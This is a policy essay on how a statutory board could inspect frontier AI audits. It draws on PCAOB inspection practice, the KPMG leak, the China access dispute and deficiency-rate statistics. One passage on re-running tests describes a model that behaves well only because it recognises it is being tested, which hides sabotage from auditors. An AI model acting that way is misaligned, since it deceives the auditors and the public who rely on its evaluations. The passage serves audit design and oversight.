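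Some limits on fees are also easier to apply than others. A ban on payment that depends on the result is easy to apply, and both SB 813 and the Forum's letter include one. Accountants also treat a client as a threat to independence when it provides too much of a firm's income, and Brundage and colleagues give 10 or 15 per cent as the usual benchmarks. An auditor needs at least seven clients of equal size to keep each below 15 per cent. If there are only five frontier developers, a specialist that audited all of them for equal fees would get 20 per cent of its income from each. The board could set a higher limit, or let auditors reduce each developer's share of their income by taking on other work, which would favour large consulting firms over specialists. Brundage and colleagues would prefer payment that does not come directly from the auditee, and make it a condition of AAL-3.

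They also want lead auditors to hold no shares in the company they audit, and other team members to disclose any they hold. Former employees of a private AI company often cannot sell their shares quickly, so a strict ban would exclude some of the people who know its systems best.

Rules on auditors taking jobs with the companies they audit need the most adaptation. Under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, a firm may not audit a company whose chief executive or finance chief worked on that company's audit for the firm within the past year. The individual may take the job, but the company must then give up its auditor. Copying this rule directly into AI auditing could backfire, because a developer could get rid of a harsh auditor by hiring its lead tester. A board could instead have a second auditor re-examine the departing tester's recent work at the developer's expense. The board's rule would also need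 to cover more than the top posts, since a developer is more likely to hire an auditor as a safety engineer than as chief executive. For moves in the other direction, Brundage and colleagues suggest that recent employees of AI companies could still do narrow technical tasks on an audit that someone else leads.

The profession's own rules are weaker than this. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, a blog post highly critical of the Forum, Bak-Coleman (2026) argues that AEF-1's employment check misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending offers. A statutory board could close those gaps with ordinary rules, some of which California has already enacted. Those rules would not remove the pressure on evaluators to protect their future access, which he also raises. Removing it would require giving the evaluator a legal right to return or preventing the client from choosing a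 replacement evaluator.

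## How inspectors examine an audit

Rules on evidence and independence protect readers only if somebody checks that auditors follow them. PCAOB inspectors check by reading the files of finished audits. In 2024 they inspected more than 230 firms and reviewed over 900 audits, according to the PCAOB's *Investor Bulletin* (2025). A board for AI auditors could adopt most of their procedure and could often go further by rerunning an auditor's tests.

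### Choosing the files

The PCAOB inspects a firm every year if it regularly audits more than 100 listed companies, and otherwise at least once every three years, with a few exceptions. George Kramer, a PCAOB lawyer for 12 years, notes in *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2026) that only six firms are inspected yearly. In the latest round, inspectors looked at 64 audits from each of the four largest firms.

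Inspectors choose most audits because they look risky. According to the PCAOB's *Basics of Inspections*, the reason might be trouble in the company's industry, a sharp change in its market value, or the past record of the audit firm or the partner in charge. Inspectors choose the rest at random, so that a firm cannot assume its audits of lower-risk clients will go unexamined. The firm has no say in the selection. Because most audits are chosen for risk, those inspected are not a representative sample of the firm's work, as the Center for Audit Quality's *Guide to PCAOB Inspections* (2021) points out on behalf of the profession.

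Inspectors read only part of the file. They pick a few areas where a mistake is likely or would matter most, such as revenue, or where the firm has had problems before.

### Reading the file and questioning the auditor

Suppose a bank estimates that it will lose $80 million on its loans. Each quarter, the bank's finance chief reviews the estimate before it goes into the accounts. The auditor relies on that review and so tests fewer loans. The inspectors find four quarterly reports in the audit file with the finance chief's signature, and a note from the auditor that the review works as a control. Controls that rely on a manager reviewing a figure are a common source of inspection findings.

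The inspectors interview the audit team. They ask what the finance chief compared the estimate with, how large a difference would have led the finance chief to question it, and whether the auditor ever saw that happen. If the team cannot point to any evidence, the signatures do not prove that the finance chief did more than sign.

Under the PCAOB's *2026 Inspection Procedures*, the inspectors next discuss the problem with the firm and read any further documents it offers. If they still see a deficiency, they send the firm a comment form describing it, and the firm may reply in writing. The firm might answer that an auditor sat in on two of the review meetings and that the notes are elsewhere in the file, which could settle the matter. If the auditor attended but wrote nothing down, the firm is in a much weaker position, because an oral explanation is not sufficient on its own under the PCAOB's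 documentation standard.

Inspectors do not redo the audit. They do not telephone borrowers, and they have no direct access to the bank's managers or books, so they rely on what the auditor kept and what the bank has published. They therefore often cannot tell whether $80 million is the wrong figure. They can, however, use the file to prove the narrower finding that the auditor had no good reason to accept it. If the bank forged its loan documents well enough to deceive a careful auditor, the copies in the file may also deceive the inspector.

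Inspectors also examine the firm's quality control system. They interview the firm's leaders and may read partners' personnel files to see whether it promotes people for careful auditing or for bringing in business. They may inspect an audit that the firm's own reviewers have checked and compare their findings with the reviewers'. If PCAOB inspectors find a serious deficiency in an audit that the reviewers passed, the firm has a problem with its reviewers as well as with that audit.

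### What the PCAOB publishes

The firm receives a draft of the inspection report and has 30 days to challenge it before the board. It then has another 30 days to ask the SEC to review the final version, although the SEC is supposed to overturn a finding only if it was "arbitrary and capricious". The published report includes the firm's response and sorts the findings into parts:

- Part I.A describes audits in which the firm issued its opinion without enough appropriate evidence. The bank's audit would go here, assuming the loan estimate was large enough to matter. The report calls the bank "Issuer A" and normally gives its industry.
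- Part I.B lists other breaches of PCAOB standards or rules, such as failing to tell a client's audit committee something that the rules required.
- Part I.C lists apparent breaches of the independence rules. The firm itself may have found some of these and reported them.
- Part II contains criticism of the firm's quality control system, and the PCAOB leaves it out of the first public version.

A Part I finding is not a penalty and usually does not mean the company's accounts are wrong. The inspectors can refer serious cases to the PCAOB's enforcement staff or to the SEC.

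The Sarbanes-Oxley Act requires the board to keep Part II secret at first. If the firm fixes the problem to the board's satisfaction within 12 months of the report, the criticism is never published. This gives firms a reason to fix problems promptly. A firm that expected the criticism to be published anyway would have more reason to spend the year disputing it.

This arrangement leaves investors to choose auditors and shares without the information, and they can wait much longer than a year for it. In a timeline that PCAOB staff drew up in 2026, inspectors examine audits of companies' 2024 accounts during 2025, and the board issues its report in March 2026. The firm then has until March 2027 to fix the problems. After that, the board must decide whether the fixes are good enough, which has taken between four months and three years. A weakness in audits of 2024 accounts might therefore not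 become public until 2030.

The secrecy also covers arguments over the draft. Deloitte's and KPMG's latest reports are dated 21 May 2026, PwC's 12 June and Ernst & Young's 22 July. A year earlier, all four had the same date. Kramer suspects that at least one firm persuaded the board or, less likely, the SEC to remove findings. He admits this is speculation, and in most circumstances the law would prevent either body from confirming or denying it. Audit committees can ask their own auditors what changed between the draft and the final report, and the firms are free to answer. An oversight board for AI auditors could avoid such suspicion by publishing how many draft findings it dropped and why, without naming the clients.

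### The KPMG leak

Inspecting a sample of audits also depends on keeping the sample secret. In 2015 KPMG had worse inspection results than its main rivals and wanted to improve them, so it hired Brian Sweet from the PCAOB's inspection staff. He took confidential documents with him and told his new colleagues which KPMG audits the board intended to inspect that year. Cynthia Holder, another inspector, followed him to KPMG. Jeffrey Wada, a PCAOB employee who had been passed over for promotion and hoped for a job at KPMG, then gave her the confidential selections for 2016 and 2017.

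The 2016 list arrived in March, shortly after KPMG had signed many of the audits on it. At the time, auditors had 45 days after their report to finish assembling the file. KPMG partners used that time to have staff review some of the listed audits again and improve the documentation. The inspectors would have taken those files as evidence of how KPMG normally worked.

In nearly two years, no PCAOB control detected the leak. The scheme ended in February 2017, when a KPMG partner reported having received early warning of an inspection. The SEC later fined the firm $50 million.

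Firms can do something similar without breaking the law. Demetrios Logothetis, who spent 40 years at Ernst & Young and has chaired the PCAOB since early 2026, said that firms work out which clients the board is likely to choose and "send an army of people" to review those files (Ho 2026, *PCAOB Chairman Logothetis Plans Overhaul of Audit Inspections to Protect Investors*). This presumably improves some of those audits, but it also makes the inspected files look better than the ones nobody expected the PCAOB to open. The board has since shortened the period for completing a file from 45 days to 14, which leaves firms less time to make such improvements.

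### The files China would not release

For most of the PCAOB's history, its inspectors could not examine audit firms in mainland China, or Hong Kong firms' work on mainland companies. Chinese law restricted the transfer of audit papers abroad, and the authorities argued that the papers might contain state secrets. The firms had registered with the PCAOB and agreed to produce documents, but they could not do so without breaking Chinese law. Meanwhile, American investors bought shares in more than 200 companies whose auditors the PCAOB had not inspected. A 2013 agreement on sharing documents for investigations did little to help.

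The stalemate ended after Luckin Coffee, a Chinese chain listed in New York, admitted in 2020 that employees had invented about $300 million of sales. That December Congress passed the Holding Foreign Companies Accountable Act without opposition. The Act required the SEC to stop trading in a company's shares if the PCAOB could not fully inspect the company's auditor for three years in a row. Congress later reduced the period to two years.

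China signed an agreement with the PCAOB in August 2022 that let inspectors choose the firms and audits themselves, see complete files and interview staff. For some sensitive items, such as personal data, inspectors could read the material but would take copies only as needed. More than 30 PCAOB staff spent nine weeks in Hong Kong that autumn examining eight audits by two firms, and found Part I.A deficiencies in seven of them. In December the PCAOB announced that it had full access.

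Years of negotiation had failed because China lost nothing by refusing. The law succeeded by making the consequences of refusing fall on the Chinese companies, which wanted American investors and could put pressure on their own government. A board for AI auditors will face the same state-secrets argument, perhaps from its own government, if an audit covers a model that an intelligence agency uses. It would need a comparable rule set in advance, for example that an audit does not meet the legal requirement if the board cannot read its file.

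### The 2026 overhaul

Logothetis wants inspectors to start with a firm's quality control system and use individual audit files to confirm how it works in practice. At present, they examine a limited set of audits and draw conclusions about the system from them, with little direct testing of the system itself. "Audit quality is produced by systems, not by isolated engagements," he said in June, according to CFO Brew's *PCAOB chair charts new course for audit inspections*. The new approach would be based on QC 1000, the new quality control standard.

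In July the PCAOB asked for comments on this approach in its *Draft 2026-2030 Strategic Plan Goals and Objectives* (2026). It intends to adopt the final plan before the end of the year. It also set up an Inspections Modernization Council to work out the details. Bramwell (2026) reported in *PCAOB Establishes Inspections Modernization Council* that the council would sit for up to 18 months but do most of its work by the end of September. Its 12 unpaid members include people from several accounting firms, Ford, Instacart, an investors' association and Canada's audit regulator.

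PCAOB staff suggested changes to inspections in slides for the council, but the board has not approved them. The number of ordinary file reviews would depend on the firm's risk, with 10 to 25 audits inspected at a large firm with lower risks and 25 to 60 at one with higher risks. Inspectors would also review extra files chosen for a specific danger or to test a particular control. Three grades would replace Parts I.A to I.C of the public report: "audit failure" or lack of independence, "improvement required", and little or no improvement required. The report would leave out minor breaches and all independence breaches that the firm had found itself.

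Logothetis compares his plan to aviation. The Federal Aviation Administration, he says, checks how an airline maintains its whole fleet, rather than picking out 55 aeroplanes and telling passengers that those are sound. He applies the same reasoning to Enron, where Andersen's technical experts told the partner what the correct accounting was and the partner ignored them. Andersen's system would have allowed the same thing on any other audit. One bad procedure can spoil hundreds of audits, and an inspector who finds it in the firm's manual can have it corrected everywhere.

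The large firms mostly agree, and have their own complaints about current inspections. RSM, one of the bigger American firms, wants inspectors to focus on whether auditors exercised sound judgement, not on "documentation formalities", according to Bloomberg Law's *Audit Board Pressed to Redesign Oversight for AI, Fraud Risks* (2026). The profession clearly has an interest in lighter inspections, but Logothetis has some evidence that the present reports have lost influence. At a meeting in Paris, a representative of one large firm told him that audit committees had "tuned out" the PCAOB, according to CFO Brew's *PCAOB chair Jim Logothetis addresses the board's credibility problem*.

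The Americans for Financial Reform Education Fund (2026), writing with the AFL-CIO, Public Citizen and other groups, opposes the change. It argues first that the plan conflicts with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which requires the board to review selected audits as well as evaluate quality control. This objection seems premature, because Logothetis has promised to keep a baseline of file reviews, as have the staff in their slides. The objection would become serious if the baseline shrank to a token number. Nobody yet knows whether the total number of reviews will rise or fall, as Ho (2026) noted in *PCAOB unveils draft strategic plan for 2026–2030, seeks public feedback*.

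The groups' second argument is much stronger. The law makes findings about individual audits public but keeps findings about quality control secret for at least a year. If inspectors spend more of their time on quality control, more of what they learn will be secret, even if the inspections improve. The board cannot change this without Congress. The public could lose a lot of information, but reports on individual audits would continue, so the groups go too far in predicting the loss of all meaningful information.

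The aviation comparison also fails because a poor audit of an honest company has no visible result, whereas an airline maintenance system that breaks down badly enough causes a crash that everybody knows about. Inspectors discover that an audit firm's system is failing mainly by opening files. An inspector could not have learned from Andersen's written policies how often partners overruled the experts. Reviewing fewer files at firms that appear less risky makes this problem worse, because past inspections are part of the evidence that a firm is low-risk. After a few years of small samples, the board would know less about the firms it trusted most. A fixed minimum of random reviews at every large firm would guard against that.

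### What an AI auditor's file would hold

A board for AI auditors could avoid much of this dispute at first. If a dozen organisations carried out 20 or 30 compulsory audits a year, the board could open every file, so there would be no secret list for an auditor to steal or predict. Inspectors would still need to choose which parts of each file to read, because an AI audit can produce millions of lines of output.

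The table expands the documentation standard's list of records and sets out what an inspector would check in each.

| Record | Contents | What an inspector would check |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | A code that identifies the exact model, with its settings, tools and safeguards | If the auditor tested the system that the report describes and customers use |
| Access log | Everything the auditor requested, and when and how the developer answered | If the developer refused or delayed anything that the report does not mention |
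| Prompts and test code | All instructions to the model, and the programs that ran and scored the tests | If the tests measure what the auditor claimed to measure |
| Raw outputs | The model's complete answers and actions, with its chain of thought where available | If the scores match what the model did |
| Excluded runs | Each run left out of the results, with the reason and the person who decided | If the exclusions changed the conclusion |
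| Developer objections | Comments on drafts, and every change that followed | If the auditor gave way without new evidence |
| Conflicts | Payments, shares, past employment and job offers for everyone on the team | If somebody should have stood aside |
| Reasoning | A memo that leads from the results to the conclusion, with contrary evidence and dissent | If an outside expert could follow it, and who overruled whom |

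The last record matters because of cases like Enron. A tester who thinks the published conclusion is too generous should be able to say so in the file, and the lead auditor should have to reply in writing.

The auditor should also seal the file on the day it issues the report. It could compute a cryptographic hash, a short code that almost certainly changes if anyone alters a single character of the file, and send the code to the board. Inspectors would later recompute the hash and compare the two. An auditor could still invent results before sealing the file, but it could not improve the file unnoticed in the weeks before an inspection, as KPMG did. Later additions would go into a separate, dated folder.

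### Inspecting one audit

Suppose a developer's framework requires extra safeguards once a model breaks into a simulated company network in more than 5 per cent of attempts. The auditor ran 400 attempts and excluded 40 because of "technical faults". It reported that the model succeeded in 6 of the remaining 360, or 1.7 per cent, and concluded that the model was below the threshold. The board sends one inspector who understands cyberattacks and one who has spent years reading audit files.

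The inspectors start with the model version and the access log. The version code matches the model that the developer released. The developer had limited each attempt to two hours, but the auditor's report says so, and the inspectors make no finding from either record.

Next they read the transcripts of all 40 excluded attempts. In 26, the simulation crashed before the model had done anything useful. In the other 14, the model had already broken into the network when the scoring program stopped. If those 14 count as successes, the model succeeded in 20 of 374 attempts, or 5.3 per cent, which is above the threshold.

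The auditor's first draft gave the figure of 5.3 per cent. The developer replied that the 14 successes were not real, because the model had used a flaw in the simulation software that no company's network would have. The auditor removed them the next day. Nobody recorded checking the developer's explanation.

The inspectors interview the lead tester without the tester's managers present. They ask who decided to drop the 14 attempts and whether anyone looked for the flaw. The tester answers that the explanation sounded right and that the developer was due to release the model two days later. The inspectors then send a comment form that sets out the 14 attempts, the developer's message and the lack of any check.

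The auditor now checks the 14 attempts, as it should have done earlier, and finds that 11 depended on the flaw and three did not. With those three added, the model succeeded in 9 of 363 attempts, or 2.5 per cent, so the original conclusion was probably right. Under the PCAOB's approach, the inspectors would still record the equivalent of a Part I.A deficiency, because the auditor did not have this evidence when it issued its report. An auditor that accepts clients' explanations without checking them will eventually accept a false one, so the deficiency matters even though recording it can look pedantic in a case like this.

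The inspectors would then check the organisation's quality control to find out whether it always lets a single tester drop results at a developer's request. They might search its other files for exclusions made after a developer had seen a draft. If the practice is common, developers and the public need to know soon. Several new models would come out during a year of secrecy, so the board should give the organisation perhaps three months to fix the problem before publishing the criticism.

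### Running the tests again

The board could also repeat some of the 400 attempts independently, with the same access the auditor had, to see if the result holds. This is called re-performance. Financial inspectors can rarely do it. They can redo an auditor's arithmetic, but they can't repeat a stock count that the auditor watched on 31 December, because the company has since sold the stock and the inspectors have no direct access to the warehouse.

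A model, by contrast, is a very large file of numbers called weights, and a developer can keep an unchanged copy. A year later an inspector can run the same test code on that copy, often for less than the original cost because the auditor has already designed the test. Repeating the test could expose faults that are hard to see in the auditor's file, including invented outputs and a scoring program that misses successes. The FRONTIER Act would let the government order repeat assessments for this purpose. An inspector would need a legal right of access to the developer's models as well as the auditor's file, a power over the auditee that PCAOB inspectors do not have.

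Auditors often test an early version of a model before release, and if the developer later deletes it, inspectors cannot repeat the tests. Anthropic promised in 2025 to preserve the weights of the models it releases and of those it uses significantly inside the company, but an early test version may be neither. The results also depend on filters, hidden instructions and software tools, which a developer may change every week. The law could require developers to preserve the whole tested system for two years. Storage would cost little, but each extra copy would need protection from theft.

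Random outputs make it harder to interpret the second result. Models usually choose among possible next words partly by chance, so the same prompt can lead to a break-in on Monday and a failure on Tuesday. Inspectors must therefore compare rates. If the auditor saw a success rate of *p*₁ in *n*₁ attempts and the inspectors saw *p*₂ in *n*₂, and *p* is the rate for all the attempts together, a standard test computes

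*z* = (*p*₂ − *p*₁) / √[*p*(1 − *p*)(1/*n*₁ + 1/*n*₂)]

A value of *z* beyond about 2 in either direction would occur by chance less than one time in 20. The auditor reported 6 successes in 360 attempts. If the inspectors see 12 in another 360, *z* is about 1.4, and a gap that large would occur by chance about one time in seven, so the inspectors should not accuse anybody. If they see 20, *z* is 2.8, and a gap that large would occur by chance only about one time in 200.

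Small samples can therefore hide large errors. Each side would need roughly 1,400 attempts to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a true rate double the auditor's 1.7 per cent. The formula also assumes that the attempts are independent. Ten attempts on the same simulated network tend to succeed or fail together, so they give much less information than ten attempts on different networks. Before it sees the second result, a board should decide how large a disagreement counts as a deficiency.

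If inspectors test a model on the developer's computers, the developer can see their prompts and may train its next model on them. Using the inspectors' own computers would require the developer to give them weights worth billions of dollars. A reasonable compromise would be to test the model in a sealed room at the developer's premises, on machines the board controls. For outputs that explain how to make a weapon, the board could adopt the arrangement used in Hong Kong, where inspectors could read sensitive items in full without routinely taking copies.

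Re-performance gives the least protection when a model can recognise a test. Suppose an auditor concludes that a model does not sabotage its users' work, but the model behaved well only because details of the task showed that it was being tested. An inspector who repeats the same prompts will see the same good behaviour and confirm a wrong conclusion. Repeating the test exactly checks how accurately the auditor ran and scored it, but cannot show that the test resembles real use.

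For claims of this kind, inspectors should repeat part of the test exactly and run the rest with changes. They could replace the obviously invented company names, use untidy files like those in a real office, or copy tasks from the developer's records of ordinary use. If the model behaves worse in the altered version, the auditor's result depended on details that should not have mattered. Inspectors could also count the passages in the raw outputs where the model mentions a test and compare that count with what the auditor disclosed, although a model may recognise a test without writing about it.

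## What deficiency rates measure

The most widely quoted result of PCAOB inspections is the deficiency rate, the share of inspected audits with at least one Part I.A deficiency. It fell from 46 per cent in 2023 to 23 per cent in 2025. Inspectors choose mostly risky audits, and their selection changes from year to year, so these figures cannot show that nearly half of American company audits were poor in 2023 or that auditors fixed half the problem in two years. A board for AI auditors would have the further problem of having very few audits to inspect.

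### The rates from 2021 to 2025

| Year of inspection | All inspected firms | Four largest US firms |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 34% | 16% |
| 2022 | 40% | 26% |
| 2023 | 46% | 26% |
| 2024 | 38% | 20% |
| 2025 | 23% | 8% |

The overall rates come from PCAOB staff reports, which staff publish before all inspections are final, so they sometimes revise the rates later. PCAOB (2022) estimated the 2021 rate at 33 per cent, up from 29 per cent in 2020, and the PCAOB raised the 2021 figure to 34 per cent a year later. The 2025 rate comes from the October 2026 staff report, which covers 780 audits by 143 firms (Jha, 2026, *PCAOB report shows continued audit quality improvement in 2025*). Thomson Reuters' *Preliminary inspection results show improvement for large audit firms this year* gives the four largest firms' rates up to 2024, including only 12 per cent in 2020.

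Smaller firms do worse, though they have improved too. Among US firms outside the global accounting networks, those that audit more than 100 listed companies had a deficiency rate of 51 per cent in 2022, 53 per cent in 2023 and 52 per cent in 2024, before it dropped to 18 per cent in 2025. The rate for similar firms with 100 or fewer listed clients fell from 65 per cent in 2023 to 53 per cent in 2024 and 32 per cent in 2025. Auditors of securities brokers, whom the PCAOB reports on separately, have improved less. Inspectors found faults in 66 per cent of the broker audits they chose in 2025, down from more than 75 per cent a year earlier, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Majority of Brokerage Audits Flagged for Faults, Watchdog Says* (2026).

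These averages hide large differences between firms. PCAOB's *Staff Update on 2023 Inspection Activities* (2024) put the rate for the six largest US firms at 34 per cent, raised by two outliers, BDO at 86 per cent and Grant Thornton at 54 per cent. In 2025 those two were at 34 and 33 per cent, while Deloitte and Ernst & Young were both at 5 per cent, according to Thomson Reuters' *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results*. The overall rate also counts every inspected audit equally, whatever the size of the company. The four largest firms audit about 80 per cent of the American stock market by value, so their rate of 8 per cent is a better guide to the audits most investors rely on than the overall 23 per cent.

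### What a deficiency means

In the PCAOB's *Staff Update on 2024 Inspection Activities* (2025), the company figures that most often led to deficiencies were revenue, inventory, acquisitions, investments, expected loan losses and long-lived assets. Many of these depend on estimates, and auditors often accepted a manager's assumption without testing it. Some did not ask customers to confirm what they owed the company and did not explain why. In audits of internal controls, auditors often relied on management reviews they had not tested, like the finance chief's review at the bank. At some smaller companies, auditors did not test whether one employee could make entries in the books without approval.

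The deficiency rate depends on which deficiencies it includes. In 2022, 40 per cent of inspected audits had a Part I.A deficiency. Adding the lesser breaches in Part I.B raises the figure to 61 per cent of the 710 audits, according to the Journal of Accountancy's *PCAOB report*. In 2024, about three-quarters of inspected audits had a deficiency of some kind, roughly twice the published rate.

A Part I.A deficiency means that the auditor lacked enough evidence for its opinion. The accounts may still be correct, but the PCAOB's staff point out that the opinion was unreliable when investors received it. After such a finding, the firm often does the missing work. Sometimes it discovers that the accounts were materially wrong, and the company has to publish corrected figures, known as a restatement.

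Restatements are rare among inspected audits. The Center for Audit Quality's *PCAOB Inspection Reports* (2026) reports one restatement among 312 audits reviewed in 2025. The figure of 312 matches the number of inspections at the six largest firms, rather than all 780 inspections. About 40 of the 312 audits had Part I.A deficiencies, so there was roughly one restatement for every 40 deficient audits.

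The Center represents the audit profession and uses the figure to argue against reading too much into inspection reports. The figure supports that argument fairly well for the accounts but less well for the audits, because an honest company's accounts can be right even if its auditor was careless. The number of restatements also depends on the auditor doing the extra work, and an auditor that finds a large error must admit that its original opinion was mistaken. More accounts could therefore be wrong than are restated.

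### Why the rate does not describe all audits

Selecting files for risk usually makes the published rate higher than the rate for all of a firm's audits. Suppose a firm does 1,000 audits a year, of which 200 are risky and 800 are ordinary. If 80 of the risky audits (40 per cent) and 40 of the ordinary ones (5 per cent) are deficient, the firm's overall rate is 120 in 1,000, or 12 per cent.

Now suppose inspectors open 40 risky files and 10 ordinary ones. On average, they will find 16 deficient audits among the risky files and half of one among the ordinary files. That is 16.5 out of 50, or 33 per cent, nearly three times the true rate. The inspectors have made no mistake, and they have found far more problems than they would have in 50 random files.

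The selection can also create a false trend. If inspectors open 30 risky and 20 ordinary files at the same firm the following year, they can expect 13 deficient audits out of 50. The published rate falls from 33 to 26 per cent although the firm's work has not changed.

A board can correct for this by reporting the two kinds of file separately and weighting each rate by that group's share of all the firm's audits: 0.2 × 40% + 0.8 × 5% = 12%. But ten ordinary files are too few to estimate the 5 per cent reliably. At that rate, there is a 60 per cent chance that none of them will be deficient, and finding none would be consistent with a true rate as high as 26 per cent.

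The PCAOB has published some figures that separate audits picked at random for inspection from those chosen for risk. From 2022 to 2024, random picks made up between 16 and 21 per cent of the audits it inspected at the annually inspected firms. For 2024, it expected Part I.A deficiencies in about 19 per cent of all its random picks, against 37 per cent of the audits chosen for risk. In 2023 the two rates were almost the same, at 39 and 40 per cent. The bias from choosing risky audits can therefore change too much from year to year for a fixed discount to remove it.

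The deficiency rate also depends on which parts of an audit file inspectors read. An audit counts as deficient if one part fails, so reading more parts, or harder ones, raises the rate. When inspectors looked at parts they rarely inspect, such as routine expenses and debt, they found deficiencies in 14 per cent of those parts in 2022, 15 per cent in 2023 and 10 per cent in 2024.

### Why the rate rose

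Changes in what inspectors chose to review probably don't explain the rise in deficiency rates after 2020. Because the pandemic's effects were hard to predict, inspectors in 2021 chose many more audits at random and looked at more unusual parts of the files, according to Jim Hamilton Blog (2022), which covers securities regulation. Both changes should normally lower the rate, but it rose.

Remote work is a more likely cause. PCAOB staff linked the rising rates to the pandemic. They later credited the larger firms with improvements that included having teams work together on site for part of the week, training junior staff better and supervising them more closely. Stricter inspectors could also have caused some of the rise. Erica Williams, who became the board's chair in 2022, publicly pressed firms to do better, and readers cannot tell from the published rates how much of the rise came from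 worse audits rather than stricter inspections.

### Why it fell

The firms' supporters say that audits got better, and for 2024 the evidence is fairly good. The deficiency rate halved among audits that inspectors picked at random, which firms cannot predict. Results also improved in the parts of files that inspectors rarely read. In September 2025 George Botic, then the board's acting chair, said early results for that year showed a further fall and credited the firms' efforts, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Major Audit Flaws Drop in Early Inspections From US Regulator* (2025). Logothetis did not become chair until February 2026, so the 2025 fall had begun to appear before he could have influenced it.

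Firms may also have prepared for the areas inspectors were likely to review. PCAOB staff publish their priorities for each year's inspections and list the deficiencies they keep finding, and a sensible firm puts its best people on those areas. Investors benefit if revenue is audited better, but the deficiency rate is then a weaker measure of the rest of the audit. Results from the randomly selected audits suggest that this was not the main cause in 2024. Jha notes that in 2025 inspectors reported fewer problems in several areas that had long produced them. This could reflect better auditing in general or good preparation.

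George Kramer, the former PCAOB lawyer who suspects that firms got draft findings removed, argues in the CLS Blue Sky Blog that the regulator has become more lenient. He calculates that chance in the selection of files would produce the fall in the four largest firms' combined deficiency rate, from 20 to 8 per cent, only once in 14,000 times, and Ernst & Young's fall from 28 to 5 per cent once in 6,000. If the earlier trend had continued, the combined rate would have been 14 to 17 per cent. He also cites the law firm King & Spalding, which wrote in July 2026 that there had "never been a better time" to challenge inspection findings successfully.

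Kramer's calculation makes luck an implausible explanation, but it assumes that inspectors chose files the same way in both years, and he asks whether they did. His trend is weaker evidence because it rests on only two or three earlier years. The four firms' rate was 12 per cent in 2020, so 8 per cent is not very surprising. Going Concern's *The PCAOB Won’t Be Wagging Their Disappointed Finger at Big 4 Firms* describes a longer pattern in which their rates fell through the 2010s and rose again in the 2020s.

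The other firms' results also complicate Kramer's theory. The deficiency rate at smaller American firms with more than 100 clients fell by 34 percentage points, which should not have happened if the board or the SEC had favoured the largest and most influential firms. The rate at foreign members of the global networks rose slightly, from 24 to 26 per cent, when it should have fallen if inspectors had become more lenient with everyone. Leniency might still explain part of the fall at one or two firms. Ernst & Young, Logothetis's former firm, had the steepest fall of the four, and Kramer reasonably wants to know whether Logothetis stood aside from decisions on its report.

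A downgraded finding is harder to detect than an omitted one, because an inspector can move a borderline case from Part I.A to the less serious Part I.B. Between 2023 and 2024 the share of inspected audits with any deficiency rose from 67 per cent to about 75 per cent, while the share with a Part I.A deficiency fell. This could have happened because auditors fixed their worst problems first, or because inspectors became more reluctant to call a problem serious.

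Other countries have not seen the same fall. The International Forum of Independent Audit Regulators, whose members include the PCAOB and its foreign counterparts, surveys inspections of the six largest global networks every year. The share of inspected audits with at least one finding fell from 47 per cent in 2014 to 26 per cent in 2022, then rose to 34 per cent in 2024 and 35 per cent in 2025, according to Accounting Today's *IFIAR sees global uptick in audit inspection problems*. Regulators in 52 jurisdictions contributed to the latest survey, and each chooses and judges files in its own way, so comparing the 35 per cent with the American 8 per cent does not show whose audits are better. The trends are more informative, because a new audit method adopted across a whole network should have helped in other countries too. The American improvement, if it is real, therefore probably came from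 changes the US firms made themselves.

Most of the fall in 2024 was probably real. The size of the fall in 2025 remains unexplained, and Logothetis said in October 2026 that his staff were still trying to identify the causes. The Center for Audit Quality treats the latest rates as a sign of meaningful progress, but warns in the same article that results may not be comparable from year to year. That warning is correct, and it applies when rates fall as well as when they rise.

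Deficiency rates may soon become harder to compare. Logothetis wants inspectors to use each firm's own internal assessments to find risky clients, according to Bloomberg Law's *US Audit Board Chair Pledges to Modernize Inspections Program* (2026). Inspectors might find more bad audits this way, but the mix of audits they inspect would change again, and a firm that underestimated its own risks could steer them towards its better work.

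### Ten AI audits a year

Small samples already make deficiency rates hard to compare in financial auditing. Accounting Today's *PCAOB inspection reports of largest audit firms show improvements* reported that in 2025 inspectors found Part I.A deficiencies in 6 of the 64 PwC audits they reviewed, so a single audit moved PwC's rate by about 1.6 percentage points. The gap between Deloitte's 5 per cent and KPMG's 13 per cent is about five audits and could easily be due to chance.

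A board for AI auditors might have ten audits to inspect in its first year, and each file would move the rate by 10 points. Suppose three are deficient. The rate is 30 per cent, but the auditors' underlying tendency to do deficient work could be much lower or higher. The Wilson method, which works better than simpler formulas when numbers are small, gives a 95 per cent interval of

(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√[*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²]) / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

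Here *p* is 0.3, *n* is 10 and *z* is 1.96. The interval runs from about 11 to 60 per cent, so these auditors might do poor work anywhere from a ninth of the time to more than half the time. If none of the ten files were deficient, the interval would still reach 28 per cent.

If the board opened all ten files, 30 per cent would be the exact rate for that year's audits, at least for the parts that inspectors read. The uncertainty matters when somebody uses the figure to predict the next audit or to claim a trend. Suppose only one file in ten is deficient the following year. Someone could announce in a press release that the rate had fallen by two-thirds. But if the four deficiencies were assigned at random among the twenty files, they would split three to one or more unevenly, in either direction, 58 per cent of the time.

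Deficiency rates for individual auditors would be misleading because they would rest on too few audits. An auditor with one deficient audit out of two has a rate of 50 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from about 9 to 91 per cent. To estimate a rate of about 30 per cent to within 10 points, the board would need to inspect about 80 of the auditor's audits. That would take eight years, and the models and tests would have changed by then.

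The formula also treats the audits as independent. If three auditors used the same faulty program to score their tests, the board would count three deficiencies, though there was only one problem to fix. Readers would learn more from a sentence about the program than from the rate.

### What to publish instead

An AI audit board should publish a short account of every deficient audit, saying which claim the auditor was checking, what evidence was missing and whether the developer had restricted the auditor's access. A missing date in a log and an unjustified decision to drop successful attacks from the results should not count as the same thing. The PCAOB already describes each Part I.A audit this way, although most people look at the rate instead.

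The account should also include whether re-performing the audit work confirmed the auditor's conclusion. The board could then report that two of three deficient audits had reached the right conclusion anyway, and that in the third the model was more dangerous than the auditor had said. Developers' customers would care far more about that third audit than about a deficiency rate of 30 per cent.

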